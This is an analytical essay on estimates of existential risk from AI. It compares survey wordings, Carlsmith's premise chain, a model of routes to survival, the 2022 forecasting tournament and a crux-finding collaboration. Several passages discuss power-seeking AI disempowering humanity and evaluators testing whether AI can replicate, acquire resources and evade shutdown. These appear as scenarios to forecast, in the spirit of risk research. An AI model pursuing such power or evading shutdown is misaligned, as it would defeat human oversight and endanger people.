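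The median answer to the impact question was 5% in AI Impacts' surveys of 2016, 2022 and 2023, though the mean fell from 14% to 9% between the last two. A separate survey of 524 AI researchers in 2019 gave a median of 2%.

### A narrower event with a higher probability

Losing control of AI is only one way AI could cause a catastrophe. Terrorists could also use AI that obeys them perfectly, for example. The loss-of-control question therefore describes a narrower event than the question about AI advances in general, so a consistent person could not give it a higher probability. Yet its median answer was 10%, compared with 5% for the general question, and its mean was 3.2 percentage points higher.

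Each respondent saw only one of the wordings, so the gap does not show that anyone was inconsistent. Grace and colleagues assigned the questions at random, so the groups should have held similar views on average. With groups this large, a gap of 3.2 points between the means would rarely arise by chance, and the 2022 survey showed a similar gap, so the wording probably caused it. Psychologists have found that adding a detail to a description can make an event seem more likely, even though the added detail cannot make it more likely. Unlike "future AI advances", "human inability to control" AI gives the reader a cause to imagine.

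The doubled median still makes the effect look larger than it was. According to Grace and colleagues, 47% of people asked about AI advances in general gave a probability of at least 10%, compared with 51% of those asked about loss of control. Because people tend to answer in round numbers, this difference of about four percentage points was enough to shift the median from 5% to 10%.

Adding the 100-year limit also narrows the event, so it should not raise the estimates, and here it did not. The median stayed at 5% and the mean fell from 16.2% to 14.4%. Taken at face value, the two means imply that almost 90% of the risk falls within the next century, but the difference between them is small enough that it could be due to chance.

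Respondents disagreed on all of these questions. Even among those who thought good outcomes from HLMI were more likely than bad ones, 48% gave extremely bad outcomes at least a 5% chance. The median of 5% therefore doesn't reflect a consensus that the risk is low but real. Grace and colleagues warn that their respondents are experts in AI research, not forecasting, and that the answers' sensitivity to wording is a reason to doubt the accuracy of the averages.

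### Newer surveys

The 2023 answers were collected within a year of ChatGPT's release, and AI has changed a great deal since. AI Impacts' *FAQ* from October 2025 mentions a 2024 round with results "coming soon". Other teams have since surveyed researchers, but often with questions that don't produce a probability.

In the summer of 2024, a team at University College London surveyed 4,260 AI researchers (Tech Brew, 2025). The UCL Centre for Responsible Innovation's *Are AI researchers concerned about the existential threat of AI?* describes their answers to an open question, "What worries you most about AI?", and concludes that the existential threat is not a widespread concern. This doesn't contradict the 2023 survey, because someone who thinks extinction 5% likely and a flood of false information almost certain could reasonably name false information as their main worry. In the 2023 survey,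 86% of respondents thought AI spreading false information deserved substantial or extreme concern, a higher share than for any other scenario listed.

In November, Sandle (2026) reported in *AI researchers sound alarm over self-improving systems and catastrophic risk* that more than half of the AI researchers in a new survey favoured slowing or stopping frontier AI development. In 2023, Grace and colleagues asked which speed of AI progress over the next five years would make respondents most optimistic about humanity's future. About 35% chose a slower pace, 38% a faster one and 27% the current one. Opinion may have moved towards caution, although the two surveys asked different questions of different people.

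Surveys that do ask for probabilities can give much higher figures when they reach different people. The research organisation Epoch AI describes a group of forecasters, roughly typical of junior professionals in the AI safety community, who answered a question about the effects of HLMI. Three-quarters gave "extremely bad" outcomes more than a 10% chance, whereas only 38% of the researchers in the 2023 survey gave them 10% or more. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event at Harvard University* (2026) reports that, before the event, the audience gave a mean of 50.5% on a version of the 2023 question about AI advances, compared with 16.2% in 2023. The audience had chosen to attend an event about existential risk, which probably explains much of the gap. But the new version also included the word "unimpeded" in brackets, which may have led people to ignore possible government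 intervention. If so, the 50.5% is partly an estimate for a world without regulation, unlike the 2023 figure.

### Multiplying the steps to disaster

An estimate built from separate steps can show how much of the risk depends on whether advanced AI arrives. Carlsmith's estimate of about 5% by 2070, for example, is the product of six probabilities.

| Premise | Probability | Product so far |
|---|---|---|
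| Building capable AI agents that plan and understand their situation becomes possible and affordable | 65% | 65% |
| People have strong incentives to build and deploy them | 80% | 52% |
| Safe agents are much harder to build than power-seeking ones that still look attractive to deploy | 40% | 20.8% |
| Some deployed agents seek power in ways that do over $1 trillion of damage | 65% | 13.5% |
| The power-seeking grows until nearly all of humanity is permanently disempowered | 40% | 5.4% |
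| This disempowerment is an existential catastrophe | 95% | 5.1% |

Carlsmith's 5.1% is unconditional because it accounts for a 35% chance that nobody can build such agents at a reasonable cost by 2070. Dividing by 65% gives 7.9%, the risk if such agents become feasible. Dividing by 52% gives 9.9%, the risk if people also have strong incentives to deploy them. Carlsmith could therefore report 5%, 8% or 10% from the same beliefs, provided he stated the condition. He later raised his unconditional estimate to more than 10%.

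Each extra premise lowers the product unless it is certain. Adding a seventh premise with a probability of 80% would reduce 5.1% to 4.1%, and adding an eighth at 80% would reduce it to 3.3%. These reductions are correct if disaster requires the added conditions and the earlier probabilities did not already allow for them. But splitting one premise into two can introduce an error. Suppose a forecaster divides the fourth premise into "some agents seek power" and "the damage exceeds $1 trillion". The two parts should still multiply to 65%, which requires about 81% for each if they are equally likely. If the forecaster instead gives each part 65% because neither seems certain, the fourth premise falls to 42% and the total falls to 3.3%, only because the list is longer.

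### Multiplying the failures of each route to survival

In *AI Survival Stories*, Cappelen, Goldstein and Hawthorne describe four ways humanity could survive: technical plateau, where scientific barriers stop AI from becoming extremely powerful; cultural plateau, where humanity bans the necessary research; alignment, where powerful AI has goals that keep it from destroying humanity; and oversight, where people reliably detect and disable any AI with the goal of destroying humanity. Humanity is destroyed only if all four fail. "Destroyed" includes extinction, a drastic fall in population lasting thousands of years, and a loss of the ability to make meaningful choices, but not merely living under AI rule. The time horizon is a few thousand years.

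If each of the four routes to survival has a 50% chance of working when the ones before it have failed, the probability of destruction is 0.5⁴, or 6.25%. Cappelen and colleagues do this calculation for several invented forecasters. Grouping the two plateau routes together separates the chance that extremely powerful AI arrives from the risk if it does.

| Forecaster | Powerful AI arrives | Destruction if it arrives | Overall probability of destruction |
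|---|---|---|---|
| Strong optimist | 1% | 1% | 0.01% |
| Moderate optimist | 25% | 25% | 6.25% |
| Alignment fan | 72% | 30% | 21.6% |
| Cultural plateau fan | 66.5% | 72% | 47.9% |
| Pessimist | 81% | 81% | 65.6% |

The moderate optimist's and the alignment fan's overall estimates differ by a factor of more than three, mostly because they disagree about whether powerful AI will arrive. They nearly agree about how dangerous it would be. In a survey that assumed its arrival, they would answer 25% and 30%.

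Adding another route to survival lowers the estimated probability of destruction. If the moderate optimist thought of a fifth route with a 50% chance of working, destruction would fall from 6.25% to 3.1% and survival would rise from 93.75% to 96.9%. A slip in the paper has the same effect. For a forecaster who gives each route between a 5% and a 25% chance of working, Cappelen and colleagues put the probability of destruction at roughly 24% to 81%. The lower end should be 32%, the chance that four routes all fail if each fails 75% of the time. It would be 24% only if there were five routes.

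Extra conditions within a route have the opposite effect. A lasting ban might require governments to agree that AI is a threat, to give up its benefits and to trust their rivals to do the same. If each condition has an 80% chance of being met, the ban has a 51% chance of working, and the moderate optimist's total is 6.1%. Adding a need for reliable inspections, also at 80%, lowers the ban's chance to 41% and raises the total to 7.4%. Analysing survival in ever finer detail can therefore bias an estimate towards pessimism, just as analysing disaster in ever finer detail can bias it towards optimism.

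The routes may also fail together. Cappelen and colleagues note that some obstacles to alignment, such as conflict between humans and AI systems, are also obstacles to oversight. Suppose the moderate optimist gives oversight a 50% chance of success in general but only 20% in a world where alignment has failed. The calculation should then use 20%, which raises the probability of destruction from 6.25% to 10%.

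Cappelen and colleagues argue that the risk is probably at least 5%. Even with an 80% chance of a plateau, keeping the total below 5% requires more than 75% confidence in alignment or oversight. They find such confidence hard to justify, because safety measures would have to keep working for thousands of years as AI becomes more powerful. A reader can accept that argument and still give a much lower probability of catastrophe by 2100.

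### The missing probabilities

Making the impact answers unconditional requires an estimate of when HLMI will arrive. Grace and colleagues asked for one, but the answers depended heavily on the wording. Respondents as a group gave a 50% chance that machines could do every task better and more cheaply than people by 2047, but their estimate for machines doing every occupation did not reach 50% until 2116. People asked to name a year for a given probability put HLMI 17 years away, and people asked to give a probability for a given year put it 34 years away.

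If the impact question's 9% applied to HLMI built by 2047, the unconditional risk would be 4.5% using the forecast for tasks, which gave a 50% chance by that year. Using the forecast for occupations, it would be between 0.9% and 4.5%, because respondents gave full automation a 10% chance by 2037 and a 50% chance only by 2116. Before asking when HLMI would arrive, Grace and colleagues told respondents to assume that science "continues without major negative disruption", so both estimates exclude futures where a large war stops AI research.

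None of these surveys included a question about the risk if HLMI never exists. Carlsmith's chain also omits this risk, because a future without capable AI agents adds nothing to his total, whatever else happens in it. Cappelen and colleagues acknowledge in a note that sophisticated AI might reduce the chance of humanity being destroyed by other means, but they don't estimate by how much. This reduction could matter a great deal over their long horizon. If other dangers carried a 1% risk of destruction per century, the total risk would be about 26% over three thousand years. The moderate optimist gives a 25% risk of destruction if extremely powerful AI is built. If that AI removed every other danger, humanity would be about as safe building it as never having it.

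## The Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament

The Forecasting Research Institute ran the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament from June to October 2022, ending a month before the release of ChatGPT. Participants estimated the chances of catastrophe and extinction from AI, nuclear weapons and natural events. In a separate question, they estimated the chance from all causes together. Müller and Bostrom, and also AI Impacts, asked researchers about AI but not about other dangers to humanity.

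The 169 participants were 89 superforecasters and 80 experts. Hadshar, who wrote up the AI results with the institute, reports 80 superforecasters and 89 experts, but also counts 88 superforecasters who answered the questions about AI. Of the experts, 32 specialised in AI, and the rest worked on biological, nuclear or climate risks, or on long-run risks in general. About 42% of the experts had attended an effective altruism meetup, compared with 9% of the superforecasters. Concern about extinction is common in that movement, so the experts may have been more worried than other people in their fields.

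Participants began with their own forecasts and revised them over four stages while debating in teams. Superforecasters and experts debated each other only in the later stages. Each team wrote up its main arguments, and the institute offered bonus payments to people who wrote persuasive explanations and predicted other participants' answers accurately.

According to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Announcing “Forecasting Existential Risks”* (2023), few participants changed their minds, even among the most active. One superforecaster thought the debate was spread too thinly over 59 questions and produced little new after the first couple of weeks, although it lasted nearly three months. Another participant recalled that people had lost energy by the time the two groups met.

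Karger, Rosenberg and colleagues (2025), in *Subjective-probability forecasts of existential risk*, suggest a less flattering explanation, that participants looked for evidence for what they already believed because nobody would soon prove them wrong. As evidence, they note that the people most worried about AI made especially extreme forecasts for the distant future but not for the near future. But anyone who expects dangerous AI in the 2040s would also give ordinary forecasts for 2024 and alarming ones for 2100.

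### Reciprocal scoring

For questions about years after 2030, the institute used reciprocal scoring, which rewards people for predicting what other forecasters will answer. It did this because it could not wait until 2100 to identify and pay the most accurate forecasters.

Each participant gave their own probability, then predicted the answers of the experts and the superforecasters. The institute later compared these predictions with the actual answers. Suppose Maria puts the chance of extinction from AI by 2100 at 10%, and predicts medians of 1% for the superforecasters and 5% for the AI experts. The actual medians were 0.38% and 3%. Her score depends on how far her predictions are from these medians, and her own 10% doesn't affect it.

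The method comes from Karger, Monrad and colleagues (2021), in *Reciprocal Scoring*. In their version, forecasters with strong track records are split into two teams. Each person gives a single forecast and earns more the closer it is to the other team's median. A forecaster who expects the other team to work hard at finding the truth can best match its answer by doing the same.

They illustrate the weak point with three forecasters, Anna, Bob and Charlie, who must say how many people pandemics will kill in the next century. Each can say zero without doing any work, 100 million after a quick search, or 500 million after serious modelling. They win a prize only if all three give the same answer. If they all say zero, nobody has a reason to change, since changing alone would lose the prize. The same is true of 100 million, so they can win without doing the serious modelling.

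Karger and Monrad propose making sure that at least one forecaster always does the serious work and that the others know this, so they have to do the work too if they want to match her. This assumes that everyone who studies the question carefully will reach the same answer. But in the tournament, the AI experts' median probability of extinction was still about eight times the superforecasters' after four months of debate.

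Reciprocal scoring can reward several things besides finding the truth:

- **Predicting a shared bias.** Someone who thinks the other forecasters are too optimistic does best by predicting optimism.
- **Ignoring private information.** A forecaster who has read an untranslated article gains nothing from it if nobody else knows about it. Large teams reduce this problem. If each of 50 people on the other team has an independent 10% chance of finding the article, the chance that they all miss it is only 0.5% (0.9 to the power of 50).
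- **Knowing the other participants.** People who have spent years discussing forecasts together may be good at guessing one another's answers.
- **Using the same source.** Astral Codex Ten's *Mantic Monday 11/15* (2021) suggests that forecasters may agree because they have all found the same good paper. The tournament's background material on AI risk listed seven earlier estimates, four of which were 5%. A participant could have guessed that the experts would say about 5% without thinking about AI at all.
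- **Cheating.** Two friends on different teams could agree on their answers in advance.

Asking for people's own forecasts separately, as the institute did, removes the temptation to misreport them to match the crowd, but it also removes any direct reward for accuracy. Maria's score for this question would be the same whether she had studied AI for weeks or picked 10% at random.

Some evidence suggests that the original version works over short periods. In June 2021, Karger and colleagues had 1,284 people forecast ten quantities, including temperatures, oil prices and COVID-19 cases, for a date less than four weeks away. They randomly assigned each person to one of three groups. The first group could win a prize for being close to the true outcome, and the second for being close to the answers of a panel of superforecasters. The third group's prize did not depend on accuracy. The first two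 groups were about equally accurate, and both beat the third. On a second measure, which accounted for each person's uncertainty, the first group did slightly better than the second.

Forecasters could look up plenty of data on oil prices and the weather, so careful people had good reason to reach similar answers, but no comparable data exist for extinction by AI. Karger, Atanasov and Tetlock (2022), in *Improving Judgments of Existential Risk*, call measures of this kind "silver-standard" and recommend treating them warily, as imperfect substitutes for checking forecasts against events.

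### The forecasts

Catastrophe again meant the death of more than 10% of humanity within five years, and extinction included any fall in the population to below 5,000. The table shows the median forecasts.

| Event | Group | By 2030 | By 2050 | By 2100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Catastrophe caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.73% | 2.13% |
| Catastrophe caused by AI | AI experts | 0.35% | 5% | 12% |
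| Extinction caused by AI | Superforecasters | 0.0001% | 0.03% | 0.38% |
| Extinction caused by AI | AI experts | 0.02% | 1.1% | 3% |
| Catastrophe from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.85% | 3.85% | 9.05% |
| Extinction from any cause | Superforecasters | 0.01% | 0.3% | 1% |

For all causes by 2100, the median expert put catastrophe at 20% and extinction at 6%.

The AI experts and superforecasters disagreed more about extinction than about catastrophe. The experts' median probability of a catastrophe by 2100 was 5.6 times the superforecasters', and their median for extinction by then was 7.9 times as high. Extinction would require the deaths of nearly everyone, and some participants argued that an AI would have little reason to hunt down the millions of people who live in remote places. Someone persuaded by this could give extinction a low probability and still think an AI takeover quite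 likely.

The medians also don't show how much forecasters within each group disagreed. The superforecasters' highest estimate of the probability of extinction from AI by 2100 was about 100 billion times their lowest nonzero estimate. Most of the AI experts' estimates ranged from about one in a thousand to near certainty.

Participants who were better at predicting others' answers, as measured by their reciprocal scores, gave lower estimates of risk. The median estimate for extinction from AI by 2100 was 0.088% among the top fifth of superforecasters by reciprocal score, compared with 0.38% among all superforecasters. It was 0.24% among the top fifth of AI experts, compared with 3% among all AI experts. If reciprocal scores are a good guide to accuracy about the distant future, the true risk is probably lower than even the median superforecaster estimated.

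However, the top fifth of AI experts was only five people. As Hadshar points out, superforecasters and experts predicted the experts' answers about equally well. Superforecasters scored higher overall because they were better at predicting other superforecasters, which may only mean that they knew how one another thought. Karger and Rosenberg's finding that the strongest believers in AI risk overestimated other people's long-range forecasts is similarly limited, because those believers could still be right about AI.

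Participants who gave AI catastrophe a low probability still treated AI as a priority. When the institute asked how to divide an extra $10,000, or the time of 100 new researchers, among different risks, both groups gave the largest share to AI. They may have thought that AI safety was short of money and people compared with work on nuclear weapons.

### Why subtracting the medians does not give background risk

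It is tempting to subtract the superforecasters' 0.38% for AI from their 1% for all causes, and to conclude that they put the background risk of extinction at 0.62%. This is a mistake, because the median of a difference is generally not the difference between the medians. Three invented forecasters show why:

| Forecaster | AI | Other causes | All causes |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | 0.10% | 0.90% | 1.00% |
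| Second | 0.38% | 0.02% | 0.40% |
| Third | 3.00% | 0.05% | 3.05% |
| Median | 0.38% | 0.05% | 1.00% |

The medians for AI and for all causes match the tournament's, but the median for other causes is 0.05%, about a twelfth of the 0.62% found by subtracting the AI median from the all-cause median. The first forecaster's answer is the median for all causes and the second's is the median for AI, so the subtraction mixes two people's views. Subtracting means would work if each person's answers were consistent and each extinction were counted under only one cause.

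Adding up the superforecasters' medians for named causes other than AI gives a much lower risk of extinction by 2100 than subtraction does. The medians were 0.074% for nuclear weapons, 0.012% for diseases (the sum of separate medians for natural and engineered ones) and 0.0043% for natural events. They total about 0.09%, a seventh of the 0.62% from subtraction. Part of the gap may come from causes the institute did not ask about, and part from combining medians. Some forecasters may also have given a total inconsistent with their answers about particular risks. The two methods are much closer for catastrophe, giving 5.85% by addition and 6.92% by subtraction.

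Subtracting the 3% from the 6% also mixes estimates from different groups of experts. The 3% is the median of 29 AI experts, while the 6% comes from the tournament's wider group of experts, including people who study nuclear war and pandemics. The same error is easier to see with the superforecasters' 1%, because subtracting the AI experts' 3% from it gives an impossible background risk of −2%.

Even if every forecaster did the subtraction correctly for their own answers, the result would not be the risk in a world without AGI. It would be the risk from other causes in the future that each of them expected, and many of them thought AGI might be part of that future. It would therefore already include some of any protection that AGI gives against other dangers. Suppose a forecaster gives AGI a 75% chance of arriving in time to affect the risk by 2100 and holds these views about extinction:

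| | If AGI arrives | If it doesn't | Weighted average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Caused by AI | 0.51% | 0% | 0.38% |
| Other causes | 0.40% | 1.28% | 0.62% |
| All causes | 0.91% | 1.28% | 1.00% |

This forecaster would answer 0.38% and 1%, like the median superforecaster, yet believes that AGI makes humanity safer. Another forecaster, who thinks the background risk is 0.62% whether or not AGI arrives, would give the same two answers. That forecaster puts all-cause risk at 1.13% with AGI and 0.62% without it, and so believes that AGI makes humanity less safe. The institute couldn't tell from its questions which of these views a forecaster held.

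### Doubts about whether AGI will arrive

In a follow-up survey after the tournament, the institute asked participants to assume that AGI exists by 2070 and to give the probability of human extinction by 2100 and by 2200. The institute defined AGI as cheap AI that can fully replace human labour, or AI that transforms the world just as profoundly. The answers help to show how much of a low forecast comes from doubt that AGI will arrive.

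| | Superforecasters | AI experts |
|---|---|---|
| Extinction from AI by 2100, from the tournament | 0.225% | 2% |
| Extinction by 2100, assuming AGI by 2070 | 1% | 6% |
| Extinction by 2200, assuming AGI by 2070 | 3% | 7% |

The figures in the first row are lower than the tournament's medians of 0.38% and 3% because they cover only people who also answered the follow-up. Assuming AGI by 2070 more than quadrupled the superforecasters' figure and tripled the experts'. Adding another century tripled the superforecasters' figure, which means they placed most of the risk after 2100, but it made little difference to the experts' figure.

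Suppose a superforecaster with these median answers thinks AGI has a 13% chance of arriving by 2070. Worlds with AGI by then contribute 13% of 1%, or 0.13 percentage points, to the overall 0.225%. The remaining 0.095 points must come from the other 87% of cases, where the risk is therefore about 0.11%. If the same person became 90% sure of AGI by 2070 and changed nothing else, their overall figure would rise to about 0.91%. Doubt about AGI's arrival would therefore account for most of the difference between 0.225% and 1%.

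This calculation is only rough, partly because the dates differ. AGI that arrives in 2085 could cause extinction by 2100, but it counts here as a case without AGI by 2070. The 0.11% therefore isn't the risk in a world where nobody builds AGI. Multiplying medians, like subtracting them, also isn't generally valid.

The follow-up is also hard to interpret because the institute asked for the chance of human extinction without mentioning a cause, whereas in the tournament it had asked for the chance that AI would cause extinction. Anyone who took the follow-up question literally would have included nuclear war and pandemics. The conditional answers of 1% and 6% are the same as the tournament's medians for extinction from all causes. If respondents did answer literally, assuming AGI by 2070 may barely have changed their views, and much of the apparent increase could come from counting all causes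 instead of only AI.

### Percentages and "1 in X"

The format of an answer can matter even more than the wording of the question. In a survey of 912 college graduates, the median respondent put the chance of human extinction by 2100 at 5%, and the chance of extinction caused by AI at 2%. The institute then ran a follow-up survey in which people answered by filling in the X in "1 in X". They first saw ten example probabilities, including a coin landing on tails (1 in 2), a person dying from lightning during their lifetime (1 in 300,000) and a random newborn becoming US president (1 in 10 million).

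| | Percentage format | "1 in X" format with examples | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extinction from any cause by 2100 | 5% (1 in 20) | 1 in 15 million | 750,000 times |
| Extinction caused by AI by 2100 | 2% (1 in 50) | 1 in 30 million | 600,000 times |

The new format made extinction seem less likely than a random baby becoming president. It's unclear whether the form of the answer or the examples caused the change, since the institute introduced both at once. People may think of percentages as running from 1 to 99, so they choose a low whole number to express "very unlikely". Alternatively, the lightning and president examples may have led people to pick very large values of X. A test that gave the same ten examples as percentages would help separate the two effects.

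Despite this, the median for AI remained a similar fraction of the median for all causes, at 40% in the first format and 50% in the second. In this survey, then, the public's sense of AI's importance relative to other dangers was much more stable than its sense of how large any of them were. But the difference between the two medians in percentage points, which matters for a decision, almost vanished in the second format.

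Nobody tested whether the format had the same effect on the tournament's participants. An employee of the Forecasting Research Institute expected a smaller effect, because most of the experts had already formed considered views and superforecasters are more used to working with probabilities. This is plausible, and the superforecasters were willing to give tiny percentages, such as 0.0001% for extinction from AI by 2030. But even a much smaller effect would matter. If the format changed the superforecasters' answers by a factor of ten, their 0.38% could have been 0.038% with a different format.

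### The first results

The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong in the largest existential risk forecasting tournament?* (2025) covers the 38 of the tournament's 172 questions that the institute could check by mid-2025. It reports that superforecasters and experts were about equally accurate overall, and that both did far better than educated members of the public. But individual participants did no better than two simple rules, one predicting no change and the other extending the current trend.

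Both groups badly underestimated progress in AI. The table shows the probability each gave to what AI systems actually achieved on four tests.

| Achievement | Superforecasters | Experts |
|---|---|---|
| Score reached on MATH, a set of competition mathematics problems | 9.3% | 21.4% |
| Score reached on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of many academic subjects | 7.2% | 25% |
| Score reached on QuALITY, a test of understanding long texts | 20.1% | 43.5% |
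| Gold-medal performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by July 2025 | 2.3% | 8.6% |
| Average | 9.7% | 24.6% |

The experts were less surprised by AI progress than the superforecasters, but this may be because specialists expect their own field to move quickly, not because they understand it better. The experts also expected faster progress in climate technology, where their forecasts were less accurate than the superforecasters'. The experts' median forecast for the 2024 cost of hydrogen made with renewable electricity was $3.50 per kilogram and the superforecasters' was $4.50, while the actual cost was $7.50. The experts predicted that machines would remove 0.60 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024 and the superforecasters predicted 0.32 million, while the actual figure was 0.01 million.

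The four AI results are also not fully independent evidence. They all depend on the rapid improvement of large language models, so a forecaster who missed that one development would have done badly on every test. Forecasters do not always underestimate AI this much. When Epoch AI reviewed a later set of forecasts for 2025, the median was close to the actual result on most AI benchmarks, although it was 20 percentage points too low on a test of cybersecurity skills.

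These errors are a good reason to think that the superforecasters' probabilities for AGI were too low. In 2022, they gave a 1% chance that the philosopher Nick Bostrom would affirm by 2030 that AGI exists, while the experts gave 9%. If AGI is likely to come sooner than the superforecasters thought, their estimates of extinction from AI by 2100 should be higher too, since those estimates were low partly because of doubt about AGI's arrival.

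But expecting AGI sooner would not bring the two groups into agreement. Even when both groups assumed AGI by 2070, the superforecasters' median probability of extinction by 2100 was 1% and the AI experts' was 6%. The benchmark results are evidence about how fast AI improves, but they provide little evidence about whether advanced AI would try to kill people or whether people could stop it.

The institute also checked whether accuracy on the 38 questions was correlated with estimates of risk by 2100, and found no significant relationship. Therefore, neither the superforecasters' record nor their mistakes about AI benchmarks are a strong reason to choose between their estimate of 0.38% and the experts' 3%.

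## How sceptics and worried experts used conditional questions

After four months of debate in the 2022 tournament, superforecasters and AI experts still disagreed widely about AI risk, and it was unclear why. In April and May 2023, Rosenberg and colleagues recruited 22 people who disagreed even more strongly and asked them to work out what divided them. In this kind of study, called an adversarial collaboration, opponents agree in advance on what evidence would change their minds. The participants looked for "cruxes", mostly events that could happen by 2030 and would change people's estimates of the risk by 2100.

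Eleven of the participants were sceptics who had put the chance of extinction from AI below 1% in the tournament. Nine were superforecasters and two were subject experts. The other eleven were AI safety researchers and generalists who knew the field well, and the organisers expected them to put the risk above 10%. Because the organisers chose people for their opposing views, the group medians don't show what experts or forecasters in general believe.

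### Eight weeks of argument

The participants read background material and argued on a private forum. Every two weeks, each had a video call with someone from the other group, in which they had to summarise each other's views. The median sceptic spent 80 hours on the project, and the median worried participant spent 31.

The two groups barely converged. The sceptics' median forecast of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 rose from 0.10% to 0.12%, and the worried group's fell from 25% to 20%. The two ranges still did not overlap at the end, when the highest forecast among the sceptics was 2% and the lowest in the worried group was 2.4%. Six worried participants lowered their forecasts, but three of them said this was because policymakers and the public had begun to take AI risk seriously that spring, after the release of GPT-4. One sceptic doubled their forecast only because most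 other people's were higher.

Misunderstanding doesn't seem to explain much of the disagreement, since each group could list most of the other's best arguments. However, a reader of the Forecasting Research Institute's summary of the project noticed that the sceptics' list of the worried group's arguments left out the first claim on the worried group's own list, that many things must go right for humanity to survive. This may be the deepest difference between the groups. Sceptics tended to multiply the probabilities of the steps that lead to extinction and got a low probability of disaster, while worried participants multiplied the probabilities of the steps that lead to survival and got a high probability of disaster. One worried participant called these habits "default-success" and "default-failure".

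Both groups thought powerful AI would probably arrive this century. The sceptics' median probability that AI would outperform humans in more than 95% of economically relevant domains by 2100 was 90%, compared with the worried group's 88%. But the sceptics expected a long delay between that point and AI dominance, because they thought some important tasks would still need people and robots would improve slowly. The median forecast for when AI would displace humans as the main force shaping the future was 2045 in the worried group and 2450 among the sceptics.

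### How a crux question works

Rosenberg and colleagues illustrate the method with an invented forecaster, Alice, who puts the chance of an AI-caused existential catastrophe by 2100 at 20%. The crux is whether, by 2030, AI will show that it can copy itself and avoid being shut down. Alice gives two more numbers:

1. The chance that this happens by 2030 is 35%.
2. If it happens, the chance of catastrophe by 2100 is 28%.

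Coherence requires the weighted branches to add up to her original forecast, which fixes the chance of catastrophe if it doesn't happen:

20% = (35% × 28%) + (65% × risk if it doesn't happen)

The first branch contributes 9.8 percentage points. The other 10.2 must come from the remaining 65% of cases, so the risk in those cases is 15.7%. In the study, participants gave only their overall forecast, the probability of the first branch and the risk within it, and the researchers calculated the risk in the remaining cases.

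This rule means that if a "yes" would make someone more worried, a "no" must make them less worried. It also limits how much a sceptic can expect to change their mind. Someone at 0.1% can't think there is more than a 10% chance that they will later put the risk at 1%, since 10% of 1% is 0.1%. Suppose a sceptic at 0.1% gives an event a 5% chance and says the risk would be 3% if it happened. Those two answers imply a total risk of at least 0.15%, which is more than the sceptic's forecast, so at least one of the numbers has to change. The researchers asked people to correct such answers and dropped the 6 sets, out of 647, that stayed inconsistent. They also dropped 7 sets that implied a risk of exactly 0% or 100% if the event didn't happen, which they took to be mistakes.

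To rank the questions, they calculated each one's "value of information", which measures how much a forecaster expects to learn from the answer. It uses the logarithmic score, the logarithm of the probability that a forecaster gave to what actually happened. If p is the original forecast and q is the forecast after learning the answer, the expected improvement in the score is:

q × log(q/p) + (1 − q) × log((1 − q)/(1 − p))

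For Alice, using logarithms to base 10, this is 0.0080 after a "yes" and 0.0027 after a "no". Weighted by 35% and 65%, the average is 0.0045. Learning whether AI will cause a catastrophe would be worth 0.217 to her, so the crux is worth about 2.1% of that maximum. Even this small share corresponds to her forecast rising by 8 percentage points after a "yes" or falling by more than 4 after a "no". An event that would change her forecast greatly can still rank low if she thinks it will almost certainly not happen.

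### The best cruxes

The table shows some of the highest-ranked questions about events by 2030. All figures are group medians.

| Event by 2030 | Group | Chance of event | Risk if it happens | Risk if it doesn't | Share of maximum information |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| At least three of five named alignment researchers halve their estimates of the risk | Worried | 20% | 6% | 32.4% | 2.43% |
| Two major powers are officially at war for at least a year | Worried | 11.5% | 40% | 18.9% | 2.04% |
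| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Worried | 25% | 25% | 22.8% | 1.35% |
| The median superforecaster puts the risk at 5% or more | Sceptics | 5% | 1% | 0.02% | 1.15% |
| Evaluators find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown | Sceptics | 1% | 1% | 0.1% | 0.90% |
| Top superforecasters give a 90% chance that technology able to cause human extinction will exist by 2100 | Sceptics | 20% | 0.75% | 0.19% | 0.45% |

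Because these figures are medians, the rows need not satisfy the coherence rule. In the last row, for example, both conditional risks are above the sceptics' overall median of about 0.1%.

For each group, the most informative event was a change of mind among people they already trusted. Seven of the nine sceptics who answered the question about alignment researchers would not have changed their forecasts if those researchers became less worried. Several popular topics were useless as cruxes. The median person in each group would have given the same forecast whether or not the US economy grew by 4% a year, and whether or not the US government required AI systems to be tested before deployment.

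The war question shows that AI-caused risk and other dangers are hard to separate. Forecasters usually count a war between major powers as background risk, but the worried group put AI-caused risk at 40% if one broke out. Two worlds that differ in their chance of war may therefore also differ in AI-caused risk.

A second measure shows how much closer two people should expect to be once they learn the answer. The best question on this measure was whether METR, an organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, or a similar group would find that AI can replicate, acquire resources and evade shutdown. Counting both a ten-minute and a one-hour version, it was the best crux for 49 of the 121 possible pairs of a sceptic and a worried participant. The forecasts of one pair, under the aliases Blake and Yael, show how it works:

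| | Blake (sceptic) | Yael (worried) | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original risk | 0.20% | 22.9% | 22.7 points |
| Chance of the finding | 15% | 31.5% | |
| Risk if evaluators find these abilities | 0.22% | 30.5% | 30.3 points |
| Risk if they don't | 0.196% | 19.4% | 19.2 points |

Rosenberg and colleagues used the geometric mean of odds to combine the two probabilities of the finding into one, 22%. With that probability as the weight, the expected gap is about 21.7 points, one point less than before. On their logarithmic measure, the disagreement shrinks by 5.35%.

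Even this small gain depends on Blake and Yael disagreeing about how likely the finding is. The expected gap would stay at 22.7 points using Yael's probability of 31.5% and fall to 20.9 using Blake's 15%. The gap narrows only if evaluators don't find the abilities, because Yael then becomes less worried. If evaluators do find them, the two end up further apart.

Some answers would probably widen the disagreement. Riley, a worried participant who put the risk at 30%, would lower that estimate to 15% if the alignment researchers halved theirs and raise it to 33.8% if they didn't. Claire, a sceptic who put the risk at 0.0000001%, wouldn't change her estimate in either case. Since both thought the researchers probably wouldn't change their minds, the expected gap grows from 30 percentage points to about 33.

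No single question about events by 2030 explained much of the disagreement, but near-term events may still matter. The researchers didn't ask how people would respond to several surprising events together, and there may be better questions that nobody proposed. With only eleven people in each group, much of the ranking below the top few questions could be due to chance.

### When a disaster lowers the forecast

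One question concerned "escalating warning shots". A "yes" requires AI to cause two events. The first must kill at least 10,000 people or do $1 billion of damage within three days. The second must come within three years of the first and kill at least 100,000 people or do $10 billion of damage within three days. Participants first spent about ten minutes on the question and later about an hour.

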